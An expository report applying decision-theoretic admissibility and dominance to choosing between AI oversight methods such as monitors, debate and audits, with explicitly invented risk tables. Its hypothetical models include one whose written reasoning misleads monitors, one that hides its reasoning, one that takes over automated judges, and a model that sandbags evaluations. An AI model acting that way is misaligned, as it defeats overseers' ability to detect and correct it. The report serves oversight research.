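# Admissibility and dominance as criteria for choosing between AI oversight methods

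## Oversight methods, possible models and what it means for one method to dominate

Statistical decision theory studies how to act on uncertain evidence, and admissibility is one of its basic criteria. A rule for acting is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. People who oversee AI systems face a similar problem. They can check a system's behavior in several ways, but they don't know what kind of system it is, and no method works on every kind. They can use admissibility to rule out some methods before they know which kind they have.

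The criterion comes from statistics and economics, and few people have applied it to AI oversight, though some economists have recently published models that come close. Most comparisons between oversight methods still have to be worked out from the definitions. Those in the table of risks further down apply standard definitions to made-up figures.

Here, an oversight method is a rule for deciding, based on what the overseer sees of a model, whether to accept or check its work, or to restrict or block the model.

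### Three families of method

A monitor is a person or an AI system that reads a model's record and gives it a suspicion score, and the overseer then checks or blocks whatever scores above a threshold. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a language model now commonly does this job. It may review the agent's actions, the agent's chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a task before acting), or both.

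In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), they hoped that both debaters would do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits consultancy to Michael and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate.

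Rules for audits and permissions determine when to inspect a model and what to let it do. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) analyse a rule under which the designer first evaluates the model, then uses the result to fix the set of actions it may take in deployment. Because inspection uses resources, *The Oversight Game* (2025) separates the question of when to apply oversight from that of how to make it effective.

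A developer can use all three on the same system. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats auditing before deployment, monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards as parts of one task.

### Why no method works on every model

A possible model is one of the kinds of AI system the overseer might be facing. Decision theorists call it a state, or a state of nature. The overseer never observes the state directly. They see only a record, which contains some actions and perhaps some written reasoning or the transcript of a debate.

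The lecture notes *Decision Theory* (2003), like any textbook, define a decision rule as a function from observations to actions. A function gives only one output for each input, so any oversight method must treat two possible models alike if they leave the same record. An action that suits one of them will then fail on the other.

Suppose a harmless model and a harmful one leave identical records. Accepting the work leads to a loss of 0 if the model is harmless and 100 if it is harmful. Blocking leads to a loss of 50 in both cases, because the overseer gives up useful work either way. An overseer who knew which model was which would accept the harmless model's work and block the harmful one's, for losses of 0 and 50. No method can achieve both, because the records give the overseer no way to tell the models apart. Always accepting gives losses of 0 and 100, always blocking gives 50 and 50,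 and accepting on the toss of a fair coin gives 25 and 75 on average.

The argument still applies when a method orders a further check, though the check can reduce the number of pairs of models it covers. The result of the check becomes part of the record, and the argument then applies to any pair of models that also give the same result on the check. The limit also weakens only gradually as the models' records begin to differ. If any given set of records is nearly as probable under one model as under the other, every method reaches each of its decisions nearly as often for both models.

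Bergemann, Koh and Morris build their theory on the premise that a capable model can look like a less capable one by underperforming on a test, but a weak model cannot look like a strong one. A high score is therefore firm evidence of ability, while a low score could come from either a weak model or a strong one that is holding back. A rule that uses only the score has to give both the same permissions.

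Researchers who work on particular methods concede the general point. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper with authors from several AI companies and institutes, recommends more research on reading models' reasoning but describes the practice, "like all other known AI oversight methods", as imperfect and liable to miss some misbehaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. In AISI's tests of frontier models before release, Taylor and colleagues found that many properties that let an overseer catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. If that continues, pairs of models that leave different records today may later leave the same record.

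### Loss, risk, dominance and admissibility

Abraham Wald (1902–1950), a mathematician who left Vienna for the United States after the Nazi takeover of 1938, developed most of the vocabulary for comparing imperfect methods. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds the main concepts already present in a 1939 article, though not always under their present names. In that article, Wald aimed to treat estimation and hypothesis testing as one problem. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, rebuilt the theory on weaker assumptions, and he presented its full form in a 1950 book of the same title.

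*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (Manski and Tetenov, 2023) summarizes Wald's procedure in three steps. The decision maker lists the states they regard as possible, eliminates every rule that another rule beats in the sense defined below, and chooses among the rest by some further criterion.

For oversight the steps need two quantities. Loss is a number for how bad an outcome is, counting both harm let through and useful work blocked. Risk is the average loss of a method on one given possible model. If d is the method, m the model, and x a record that the model might leave, then

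R(m, d) = Σ P(x | m) · L(m, d(x)),

where the sum runs over all records, P(x | m) is the chance that model m leaves record x, d(x) is the decision the method attaches to that record, and L is the loss. The risk depends on the model. A method therefore has a whole row of risks, one for each possible model, and comparing two methods means comparing two rows.

Method A dominates method B if R(m, A) ≤ R(m, B) for every possible model m and R(m, A) < R(m, B) for at least one. Economists often call this weak dominance. Strict dominance requires A to have a lower risk than B on every possible model. In this report, "dominates" on its own means weak dominance.

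An overseer can also choose between methods at random. A mixture uses method A with a fixed probability w and method B with probability 1 − w. Its risk on each model is the weighted average w · R(m, A) + (1 − w) · R(m, B), provided that the model behaves the same way under both methods. The lecture notes *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods* illustrate this with a commuter. Driving has a loss of 3 in rain and 5 in sunshine, while public transport has a loss of 5 in rain and 2 in sunshine. A commuter who drives with probability 3/5 and otherwise takes public transport has an average loss of 3.8 in either weather, which neither option gives alone.

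A method is admissible, or undominated, if no available method or mixture of available methods dominates it. Admissibility therefore depends on which methods are available, as one of the verdicts below shows.

### A table of invented risks

Three possible models and six methods are enough to illustrate the definitions. The transparent model's written reasoning shows its faults. The persuasive model's reasoning misleads its readers. The quiet model reasons without writing its reasoning down, which researchers have begun to observe in frontier systems.

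| Method | Transparent model | Persuasive model | Quiet model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reviewer | 40 | 45 | 70 |
| Action monitor | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Action-and-reasoning monitor | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Monitor reading a summary | 24 | 42 | 60 |
| Debate | 18 | 34 | 60 |
| Block everything | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The numbers are illustrative. No experiment produced them, and nothing about real monitors or real debates follows from them. Lower is better.

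The figure in one cell could arise as follows. Suppose the transparent model's harmful acts would cause an average loss of 50 per task if the overseer let them all through, and blocking all its useful work would also cause a loss of 50. An action monitor with a catch rate of one half lets through harmful acts that cause a loss of 25. If its false alarm rate is one tenth, blocked useful work adds a loss of 5, so its risk is 30. Blocking everything prevents all the harm but loses all the useful work, so its risk is 50.

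The monitors' results depend on what each one reads. The action monitor ignores the written reasoning, so its risk is 30 on both the transparent and the persuasive model. Adding the reasoning cuts the risk to 10 when the reasoning is candid and raises it to 50 when the reasoning is written to persuade. The monitor that reads a summary of the reasoning shows smaller versions of both effects. The quiet model gives no reasoning to read or summarise, so all three monitors have the same risk of 60.

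### The action monitor and the unaided reviewer

The action monitor strictly dominates the unaided reviewer because its loss is lower under every possible model (30 against 40, 30 against 45, and 60 against 70). An overseer who can use either has no reason to prefer the reviewer, whatever they think about the model. The only way to justify choosing the reviewer is to dispute the inputs. For instance, if the monitor is expensive to run, its price should be included in the loss, which would raise the monitor's figures.

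A better-equipped method does not always dominate a worse-equipped one. The action-and-reasoning monitor reads more than any other monitor in the table, but it does not dominate the unaided reviewer, because its risk on the persuasive model is 50, compared with 45 for the reviewer.

### The summary monitor and a coin

If an overseer has only the reviewer and the three monitors, no single method dominates the monitor that reads a summary, whose figures are 24, 42 and 60. The action monitor is better on the persuasive model (30 against 42) but worse on the transparent one (30 against 24). The action-and-reasoning monitor is better on the transparent model (10 against 24) but worse on the persuasive one (50 against 42). The reviewer is worse on every model.

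A coin does. If the overseer tosses a fair coin for each task and runs the action monitor on heads and the action-and-reasoning monitor on tails, the risks are

- transparent model: ½ · 30 + ½ · 10 = 20, against 24;
- persuasive model: ½ · 30 + ½ · 50 = 40, against 42;
- quiet model: ½ · 60 + ½ · 60 = 60, against 60.

That is lower for two models and equal for the third, so the mixture dominates the summary monitor, though not strictly. The same holds for any probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.7. The summary monitor is a compromise between reading the reasoning and ignoring it, and the overseer can get a better one by choosing at random between those two extremes. They can conclude this without any view about which model they face.

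Once debate is back on the list, the coin is unnecessary, because debate (18, 34 and 60) dominates the summary monitor by itself. Debate also dominates the fair-coin mixture (18 against 20, 34 against 40), so the mixture was admissible on the shorter list but is not on the full one. Adding a method can make others inadmissible in this way, but it can never make an already dominated method admissible. "Admissible" therefore always means "admissible among these methods", and an overseer who forgot to list a good option may be keeping a bad one.

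### Blocking everything

Blocking everything, the method in the last row, is admissible, though it doesn't look like a serious option. Its risk on the quiet model is 50, and every other method's is at least 60, so any mixture that gives weight to another method has a risk above 50 on that model. No other method or mixture therefore dominates blocking everything. On the transparent model, however, its risk is five times that of the action-and-reasoning monitor.

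An admissible method can still be a bad one, because any method that is the sole best on one possible model is safe from elimination, however badly it does on the others. Statisticians have long known this about estimators. An exercise in *Decision Theory* asks students to show that, for estimating the mean of a normal distribution under squared-error loss, an estimator that ignores the data and always gives the same answer is admissible. If that answer is always 5 and the true mean is exactly 5, the estimator makes no error, and a rival could equal it there only by also answering 5 with probability one.

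The closest published model to the oversight case, in *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), has the same feature. A designer gains 1 for each person a treatment helps, loses 1 for each person it harms, and may let an AI of unknown alignment choose whom to treat. If treatment helps 60 per cent of a group and harms the rest, treating everyone leaves the AI nothing to decide and yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per person, whether or not the AI is aligned. Letting an AI with unrestricted data pick 60 per cent of the group yields 0.6 at best. At worst, a hostile AI picks everyone the treatment harms and fills the quota with a third of the others, which yields 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. Neither choice is better in both the best and the worst case. Treating everyone, which amounts to full distrust of the AI, is one end of the paper's frontier of best- and worst-case payoffs.

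Doing nothing can also be inadmissible, however. The commuter in *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods* could stay at home, with a loss of 25 in any weather. The loss from driving is never more than 5, so staying at home is inadmissible. Blocking everything is admissible only because of the quiet model. Without that model (the last column), the action monitor (30, 30) strictly dominates it (50, 50). Whether a method is admissible therefore depends on which models the overseer regards as possible. Adding an exotic model on which only the most cautious method does well protects that method from elimination.

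Four of the six methods remain. The action monitor has the lowest risk on the persuasive model, the action-and-reasoning monitor has the lowest on the transparent model, and blocking everything has the lowest on the quiet model. Debate doesn't have the lowest risk on any model, but it remains because its risks on the transparent and persuasive models add up to 52. Every other method's add up to 60 or more, so no mixture of the others can be as good as debate on both. Manski and Tetenov call eliminating dominated rules uncontroversial and report no consensus on how to choose among the rest. For cases without a prior (a set of probabilities over the possible models), Wald suggested minimax, which means choosing the method whose highest risk is lowest. Others have preferred to minimise regret.

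### Averages, Pareto efficiency and stochastic dominance

Three other comparisons resemble dominance closely enough to cause confusion.

A lower average risk is a weaker result than dominance. With equal weight on each of the three models, debate has an average risk of about 37, compared with 40 for both the action monitor and the action-and-reasoning monitor, and 50 for blocking everything. But debate does not dominate the action monitor, because on the persuasive model it has a risk of 34 against 30. If the persuasive model has a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the action monitor has the lower average, at 33 against 35 for debate. No change of weights can reverse a dominance verdict in this way. Work that starts from beliefs can go further than dominance does. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), for example, considers when a person should delegate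 to an AI given their uncertainty about it. The recommendations of such an analysis depend on the beliefs it starts from.

Pareto efficiency uses the same inequalities with people in place of possible models. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other allocation makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. But the people all exist, and each gets their own share, so a trade between them raises questions of fairness. The columns of the risk table are rival descriptions of a single system. At most one of them is true, and it makes sense to ask how probable each is. A change can also meet one criterion and fail the other. A new monitor might lower the total loss on every possible model but send most of its false alarms to one group of users. It would dominate the old monitor and leave those users worse off. The two axes of Fudenberg and Liang's Pareto frontier are the best and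 worst cases for the same designer, so their frontier concerns dominance rather than division among people.

Stochastic dominance compares lotteries by their whole distribution of outcomes. One lottery over losses stochastically dominates another if its chance of a loss above any given level is never higher, and is lower for at least one level. The comparison does not depend on which state brings which loss. Suppose the transparent and the persuasive model are equally likely. One method loses 10 on the transparent model and 50 on the persuasive one, while another loses 51 and 11. The first method's lottery (10 or 50) stochastically dominates the second's (11 or 51). But neither method dominates the other, because the first does better on the transparent model and the second does better on the persuasive one.

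A method can also dominate in risk and still lose far more on some tasks, because risk is an average and ignores how the losses spread around it. A method that loses exactly 30 on every task has a risk of 30. One that loses nothing on 99 tasks and 2,900 on the hundredth has a risk of 29. If these risks are the same on every possible model, the second method dominates. Manski and Tetenov see no compelling reason to look at mean loss alone. They propose comparing the full distributions of loss, state by state, and prove that this agrees with Wald's criterion when the loss can take only two values in each state. A choice between accepting and blocking, with a fixed loss for each, meets that condition. Oversight of systems that might do something catastrophic once in ten thousand tasks does not obviously meet it, and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) requires any method meant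 for superhuman AI to prevent rare, catastrophic actions. An overseer who shares that worry can raise the loss assigned to catastrophes until the averages reflect it, but then has to defend the number.

### What published comparisons report

Published comparisons of oversight methods mostly report average accuracy. Kenton and colleagues measured the mean accuracy of judges on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Their single adviser argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, so the average gives the two cases equal weight. The experimenters chose that weighting, and they think it probably makes the single adviser a weak baseline for debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also gives all its results as percentages of correct answers, with a new protocol ahead of debate in 10 of 12 conditions. Those conditions differ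 in the questions, the judge and the pair of advising models, but none corresponds to a kind of model in the table, candid or misleading. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors which read the reasoning outperform monitors which read only the actions in practical settings. This is good evidence about the models tested, but it doesn't show what would happen with a model whose reasoning misleads.

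Some studies do report finer results. In one variant of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues let the AI choose which answer to defend. Judges did slightly worse with debate than with a single adviser when the AI chose the right answer, but much better when it chose the wrong one. If each case gets its own column, neither method dominates, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. The columns could also be divided by the strength of the overseen system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work on four oversight games. In that work, debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability, and every method's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger. A real table of risks would need figures of this kind for each method on each kind of model, and would need to count false alarms as well as missed harm.

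## Why every undominated method is best under some belief about the model

Four of the six methods in the table of invented risks are admissible, so dominance alone cannot rank them. Each of the four is the best choice under some prior. Whatever the numbers in the table, every admissible method has a prior under which no available method has a lower average loss, as long as the list of possible models is finite and the overseer can mix methods.

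Statisticians call this the complete class theorem and credit it to Wald. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) treats the case of finitely many states and decisions, which is enough for a table of risks. A class of methods is complete if every method outside it is dominated by some method inside it. One such class consists of the methods and mixtures that are best under some prior.

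### The prior that each method needs

If p(m) is the prior probability of model m, the average loss of method d is Σ p(m) · R(m, d), summed over all possible models. Statisticians call a method that minimises this average a Bayes rule for p. The table below applies the formula to the invented risks under four priors. Each heading gives the percentage probabilities of the transparent, persuasive and quiet models, in that order.

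| Method | 50 / 50 / 0 | 80 / 20 / 0 | 10 / 90 / 0 | 10 / 10 / 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reviewer | 42.5 | 41 | 44.5 | 64.5 |
| Action monitor | 30 | 30 | 30 | 54 |
| Action-and-reasoning monitor | 30 | 18 | 46 | 54 |
| Monitor reading a summary | 33 | 27.6 | 40.2 | 54.6 |
| Debate | 26 | 21.2 | 32.4 | 53.2 |
| Block everything | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A different method is best in each column, and these four methods are the admissible ones. The reviewer and the summary monitor are never best, under these or any other probabilities.

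Debate is best for an overseer who cannot tell which model they face, though one who knew would never need it. When the transparent and persuasive models are equally likely, debate has an average loss of 26, compared with 30 for the action monitor and 30 for the action-and-reasoning monitor.

Blocking everything is best only under a much more lopsided prior. Let q be the probability of the quiet model, and split the rest evenly between the other two. Debate then has an average loss of 26(1 − q) + 60q = 26 + 34q, while blocking always has a loss of 50. Blocking is better once q exceeds 12/17, or about 71 per cent. This threshold falls to 2/3 if the rest goes entirely to the persuasive model and rises to 4/5 if it goes entirely to the transparent model. On these figures, anyone who blocks everything is acting as if the quiet model had a probability of at least two thirds.

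### The proof for two models

If we set aside the quiet model for now, each method has two risks, and we can plot it as a point with its risk on the transparent model on the horizontal axis and its risk on the persuasive model on the vertical axis. Debate is at (18, 34), the action monitor at (30, 30), the action-and-reasoning monitor at (10, 50) and blocking at (50, 50). A mixture of two methods lies on the straight line between their points. The methods and their mixtures therefore fill a solid shape without dents, which statisticians call the risk set. Here it is a four-sided figure with those four points as corners. The reviewer (40, 45) and the summary monitor (24, 42) lie inside it.

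One point dominates another if it is further left without being higher, or lower without being further right. A method is therefore admissible if the risk set contains no other point in the quadrant below and to the left of it. In this example the admissible points form two edges, one from the action-and-reasoning monitor down to debate and the other from debate down to the action monitor.

Priors come in as straight lines. If the transparent model has probability p, all the points with average loss c lie on the line

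p · x + (1 − p) · y = c,

which slopes down at a rate of p/(1 − p). A smaller c moves the line down and to the left. To find the best method for p, start with a line below the risk set and raise it until it touches. The point of contact has the lowest average loss that any method can achieve. Lecture notes by Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, prove the theorem at the blackboard in this way, by tilting the line through every downward slope and watching where it touches.

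It remains to show that every admissible point has such a line. Take an admissible method with risks (r₁, r₂), and consider all the points that are strictly lower on both axes, whether or not any method reaches them. They form a quadrant with its corner at (r₁, r₂). Because the method is admissible, the quadrant and the risk set have no point in common. Both are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside the set. A standard theorem of geometry says that a straight line can separate two convex sets that do not overlap. So there are numbers a₁ and a₂, not both zero, and a number c such that

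a₁x + a₂y ≥ c on the risk set, and a₁x + a₂y ≤ c on the quadrant.

The line must pass through (r₁, r₂), because that point belongs to the risk set and the quadrant comes arbitrarily close to it. Neither a₁ nor a₂ can be negative. The quadrant extends without limit to the left and downwards, so with a negative a₁, for example, points far enough to the left would make a₁x + a₂y exceed c. Now divide both numbers by their sum, and write p for a₁/(a₁ + a₂). For every point (x, y) in the risk set,

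p · r₁ + (1 − p) · r₂ ≤ p · x + (1 − p) · y.

The left side is the chosen method's average loss under the prior p, and the right side is any rival's. The chosen method is therefore best under p, which completes the proof.

At debate's corner of the risk set, one edge falls by 2 for each unit to the right and the other falls by 1/3. Any line through that corner with a slope between these touches the set only at debate. If p is the probability of the transparent model, solving p/(1 − p) = 1/3 and p/(1 − p) = 2 gives p = 1/4 and p = 2/3, so debate is the best method when p is between these values. The action monitor is best when p is below 1/4, and the action-and-reasoning monitor is best when p is above 2/3.

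### Any finite number of models

With three models, each method is a point in three-dimensional space, and a plane replaces the line. With k models, the risk set lies in k dimensions, and the separating surface has the equation a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ = c. None of the coefficients can be negative, for the same reason as before, and dividing them by their sum turns them into k probabilities. Rougier (2015) writes out this general case in *Statistical Decision Theory*, an earlier version of the same notes.

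The theorem guarantees that a suitable prior exists. It does not imply that the overseer holds that prior or should choose a method by writing down probabilities. For example, a team might adopt debate because it seemed a sensible compromise. If the quiet model is ruled out, the team has made the same choice as someone who gives the transparent model a probability of one half.

### Priors with and without zeros

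Conversely, a method is admissible if it is best under a prior that gives every possible model a positive probability. If a rival dominated it, the rival would have a lower risk on at least one model and no higher risk on any other. Since every model has a positive probability, the rival's average loss would be lower, so the original method would not be best.

The argument fails if the prior gives any model zero probability, because the rival's advantage may be on that model and so not affect the average. Suppose blocking is not an option and the overseer is certain that the model is quiet. The three monitors and debate then all have an average loss of 60, and the reviewer has 70. The summary monitor is among the best methods under that prior, even though debate dominates it by having lower risks on the other two models. If the overseer gave either of those models even a very small probability,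 debate would have a lower average loss than the summary monitor.

If only one method is best under a belief, that method is undominated even if the belief gives some models zero probability. For example, when all six methods are available and the overseer is certain of the quiet model, blocking everything is the only best method.

Rougier warns that an admissible method does not necessarily dominate an inadmissible one. In the table, blocking everything is admissible and the unaided reviewer is not, but the reviewer has lower risks on the transparent model (40 against 50) and the persuasive one (45 against 50). An overseer who learns that their current method is inadmissible should look for a method that dominates it, because switching to an arbitrary admissible method may make things worse.

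### The general result, and games as a special case

Economists know the same theorem from the theory of games. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, prove a general version that covers both fields. They consider a finite set of actions and a set of situations, with a utility for each action in each situation. A situation may be a belief about the state of the world, but it may also be an attitude to risk or a decision problem that someone has to solve with the help of a signal, which is the setting of Blackwell's theorem on comparing sources of information. For beliefs over a finite list of states, their results amount to three equivalences:

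- An action is best under some belief exactly when no mixture strictly dominates it.
- An action is best under some belief without zeros exactly when no mixture weakly dominates it.
- An action is the only best one under some belief exactly when no mixture of other actions weakly dominates it or has the same utility in every state.

If the states are an opponent's possible strategies, the equivalences for strict and weak dominance become two lemmas that David Pearce published in 1984. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) states them for two players. A strategy is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best response to any belief about what the opponent will do, and weakly dominated exactly when it is not a best response to any belief that gives every opposing strategy positive probability. Pearce's proof relied on the existence of equilibria in zero-sum games, whereas Cheng and Börgers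 use only separating planes. An overseer is in the position of Pearce's player, with possible models in place of the opponent's strategies. The lemmas apply even if the model has no goals and does not act strategically.

The equivalence for sole winners shows which methods are worth keeping. A coin toss between debate and the action monitor is admissible, but it is never the only best choice, because any prior that makes it best also makes debate and the action monitor best. An overseer who has settled on a prior therefore never needs to randomise. Cheng and Börgers also show that, under their assumptions, the actions that are sometimes the only best choice form the smallest set that contains a best action for every situation. In the table, these are the four admissible methods. An organisation could discard the reviewer and the summary monitor before forming a view about the model and still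 have a best method available whatever view it later formed. Discarding any of the other four would leave it worse off under some priors.

### Mixtures and other assumptions

The theorem fails if dominance is checked only against single methods and not against mixtures of them. Cheng and Börgers give a small example, using payoffs rather than losses. One action yields 0 in one state and 1 in another, a second yields 1 and 0, and a third yields 0.4 in both. Neither of the first two dominates the third, yet the third is never best, because under any belief about the states at least one of the first two has an expected payoff of 0.5 or more. An equal mixture of the first two yields an expected 0.5 in both states, so it dominates the third. If the third action yielded 0.7 instead, no mixture would dominate it, and it would be best when the two states are equally likely.

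The summary monitor is like the action with a payoff of 0.4. Suppose we use the shorter list, with only the reviewer and the three monitors, and rule out the quiet model. If the transparent model has probability p, the summary monitor's average loss is 42 − 18p. This is no higher than the action monitor's 30 only if p is at least 2/3, and no higher than the action-and-reasoning monitor's 50 − 40p only if p is at most 4/11. Both conditions cannot hold, so the summary monitor is never best.

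Cheng and Börgers' method of proof, which they take from the economist Peter Fishburn, turns a failure of this kind directly into a dominating mixture. Instead of plotting methods by their risks, one plots priors by how far each rival improves on the method in question. At a given p, the action monitor improves on the summary monitor by 12 − 18p and the action-and-reasoning monitor improves on it by 22p − 8. As p goes from 0 to 1, these pairs trace a line segment from (12, −8) to (−6, 14). The segment never enters the region where both numbers are zero or negative, because at every p at least one rival does better. A line through the origin can therefore keep the whole segment on its positive side, and the coefficients of that line are the weights of the mixture. If w is the weight on the action monitor, the conditions at the two ends are

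12w − 8(1 − w) > 0 and −6w + 14(1 − w) > 0,

which give w > 0.4 and w < 0.7. These are the limits on the probability of heads within which the coin dominates the summary monitor.

The proof for weak dominance needs a slightly stronger separation result than the textbook one, because the mixture must be strictly better somewhere. Fishburn stated it in 1975 and referred readers to an earlier paper for a similar proof. Cheng and Börgers (2025) give the full proof in an online appendix to *Dominance and Optimality*.

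An action that is never best can also escape strict dominance when the set of situations is missing part of its boundary. In another of Cheng and Börgers' examples, which depends on such a gap, a situation is a pair of numbers (y₁, y₂), and three actions have payoffs y₁, y₂ and 0. At least one of the two numbers is positive in every allowed situation, so the action with payoff 0 is never best. But no mixture of the other two strictly dominates it, because an unequal mixture has a negative payoff in some situations close to (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and an equal mixture has a payoff of exactly 0 in some allowed situations. The set of all priors over a finite list of models includes its whole boundary, so an overseer with such a list does not face this problem.

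A more practical complication is that an overseer can often adjust a threshold continuously, and so has infinitely many methods to choose from. Suppose a monitor has a setting t that can take any value from 0 to 1, and its risks are 100t² on the transparent model and 100(1 − t)² on the persuasive one. The setting t = 0 is admissible because no other setting or mixture of settings has zero risk on the transparent model. If the overseer assigns probability p to the transparent model, the best setting is t = 1 − p, so t = 0 is best only when p = 1. That prior satisfies the theorem, but it gives the persuasive model zero probability. With finitely many methods, every admissible method is also best under some prior that gives every model a positive probability.

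### Disputes between admissible methods

Suppose two overseers accept the same table of risks, but one chooses debate and the other chooses the action-and-reasoning monitor. Debate's loss is 8 higher on the transparent model, 16 lower on the persuasive model and the same on the quiet one, so debate has the lower average loss exactly when the persuasive model is more than half as likely as the transparent one. If each overseer has chosen a method with the lowest average loss under their own beliefs, they must disagree about the relative likelihood of these two models, unless both think the persuasive model is exactly half as likely and are indifferent between the methods. Evidence about which kind of model they have might settle the disagreement, but further measurements of how debate performs on each kind would not, since they already agree on those figures.

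They could instead agree on the odds and disagree about losses. Suppose both think the transparent and persuasive models are equally likely, but one thinks losses on the persuasive model should count for a third as much, perhaps because such a model would handle less important work. Debate's advantage on that model then shrinks from 16 to about 5.3, which is too small to make up for its disadvantage of 8 on the transparent model. Multiplying all the losses on one model by a constant affects the choice in the same way as multiplying that model's odds by the constant. Someone who sees only which method an overseer picks therefore can't tell whether the overseer considers the persuasive model unlikely or unimportant.

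Changes of that kind affect which admissible method is best but not which methods are admissible, though other changes to the losses can affect that too. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, characterise the changes in payoffs that can only enlarge the undominated set in every decision problem, and those that can only shrink it. Apart from degenerate cases that make payoffs constant, both kinds must treat each state separately and preserve the order of payoffs within it. Changes that make the decision maker more risk-averse within each state enlarge the set, and changes that make them less risk-averse shrink it.

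The summary monitor shows why. Suppose the overseer tosses the coin once for a whole deployment, and large average losses are disproportionately bad, so that the cube of each figure in the table is a better measure of the damage. On the transparent model, the summary monitor scores 24³ = 13,824, while the fair coin scores the average of 30³ and 10³, which is 14,000. On the persuasive model the figures are 74,088 and 76,000, so the coin is now worse on both models. No other weighting of the two monitors matches the summary monitor on both, because the weight on the action monitor would have to be below 0.494 for the transparent model and above 0.519 for the persuasive model. The summary monitor is therefore now admissible on the shorter list of methods, and it is the best choice if the quiet model is ruled out and the probability of the transparent model is between about 0.78 and 0.80.

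Dominance by a single method is less sensitive to how losses are measured. Debate still dominates the summary monitor after the losses are cubed, because cubing preserves the order of the figures in each column. A verdict that depends on a coin toss between methods therefore requires more agreement about losses than a verdict based on a single method.

### Verdicts depend on the list of models

The action monitor beats the unaided reviewer on every model in the table, but none of these models can attack the overseer's tools. We can add a fourth kind of model, which can take over any automated judge. We assume its risk is 80 under each monitor and under debate, because the judge now approves whatever the model proposes. Blocking everything still has a risk of 50, and the unaided reviewer, who uses no automated judge, has a risk of 45.

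The reviewer now has the lowest risk on one possible model, so no method or mixture dominates it, even though the reviewer and the figures for the three original models are unchanged. Two overseers who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about whether to rule out the reviewer if only one of them considers the fourth model possible.

The complete class theorem can be used to work out how probable the fourth model must be for the reviewer to be the best choice. If the three original models are equally likely, the reviewer has the lowest average loss once the fourth model's probability passes about 29 per cent. At 5 per cent the reviewer is still admissible but is a poor choice, with an average loss of about 51, compared with 39 for debate.

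Adding models to the list usually makes it harder to eliminate a monitor, because a rival has to do at least as well on every model. The exception is when two monitors have identical risks on every model in the old list. If their risks differ on a new model, the monitor with the lower risk dominates the other.

A shorter list of possible models can allow more methods to be eliminated. *Undominated Mechanisms* (Börgers, Li and Wang, 2024) shows how large this effect can be when selling a single object. If the seller knows only the range of values that the buyer might place on the object, no fixed price within that range is dominated. Suppose instead that the seller knows the buyer's value follows one of two distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. The chance that the value is below v is v under the first and v² under the second, so a price p earns an average of p(1 − p) or p(1 − p²), respectively.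 A price of 1/2 then dominates every lower price, and a price of about 0.577 dominates every higher one, leaving only the prices from 1/2 to about 0.577. Evidence that rules out whole classes of model could narrow an overseer's choice in the same way, even if it gave no probabilities for the remaining classes.

### Stein's example

Admissibility can also give surprising results when an overseer makes many judgements at once. In the best-known case, the statistician Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that the standard way of estimating several averages together is inadmissible.

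Suppose there are N unknown quantities μ₁, …, μ_N, with one measurement zᵢ of each. The measurements are independent and normally distributed around the true values with variance 1. The loss is the total squared error, (estimate₁ − μ₁)² + … + (estimate_N − μ_N)². The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Each estimate then has an expected squared error of 1, so the risk is N whatever the true values are.

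Stein and his student Willard James published a better estimator in 1961. It multiplies every measurement by the same factor:

estimateᵢ = (1 − (N − 2)/S) · zᵢ, where S = z₁² + … + z_N².

When S exceeds N − 2, this pulls all the measurements towards zero, and it pulls harder when they are close to zero overall. With three or more quantities, its total risk is lower than N for every possible set of true values, so the obvious estimator is inadmissible.

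The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a short proof. For any estimator that varies smoothly with the data, integration by parts shows that

risk = E[Σ(zᵢ − estimateᵢ)²] − N + 2 · E[Σ ∂estimateᵢ/∂zᵢ],

where E stands for the expected value and the last term adds up how strongly each estimate responds to its own measurement. For the James–Stein estimator, the sum inside the first expectation is (N − 2)²/S and the sum of the responses is N − (N − 2)²/S. Putting these in gives

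risk = N − (N − 2)² · E[1/S],

which is below N whenever N is at least 3. The saving is greatest when all the true values are zero. In that case E[1/S] = 1/(N − 2), so the risk is N − (N − 2) = 2. With ten quantities, total risk falls from 10 to 2.

With a single quantity, the obvious estimate, zᵢ, is admissible even though no actual prior makes it the best estimate. This doesn't contradict the complete class theorem, because the theorem requires a finite list of possible states and the true values here can be any real numbers. The chapter shows that when each μᵢ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance A, the best estimate is zᵢ · A/(A + 1). This approaches zᵢ as A grows, so the obvious estimator is a limit of Bayes rules. Such a limit may or may not be admissible, and this one is admissible with one or two quantities but not with three or more.

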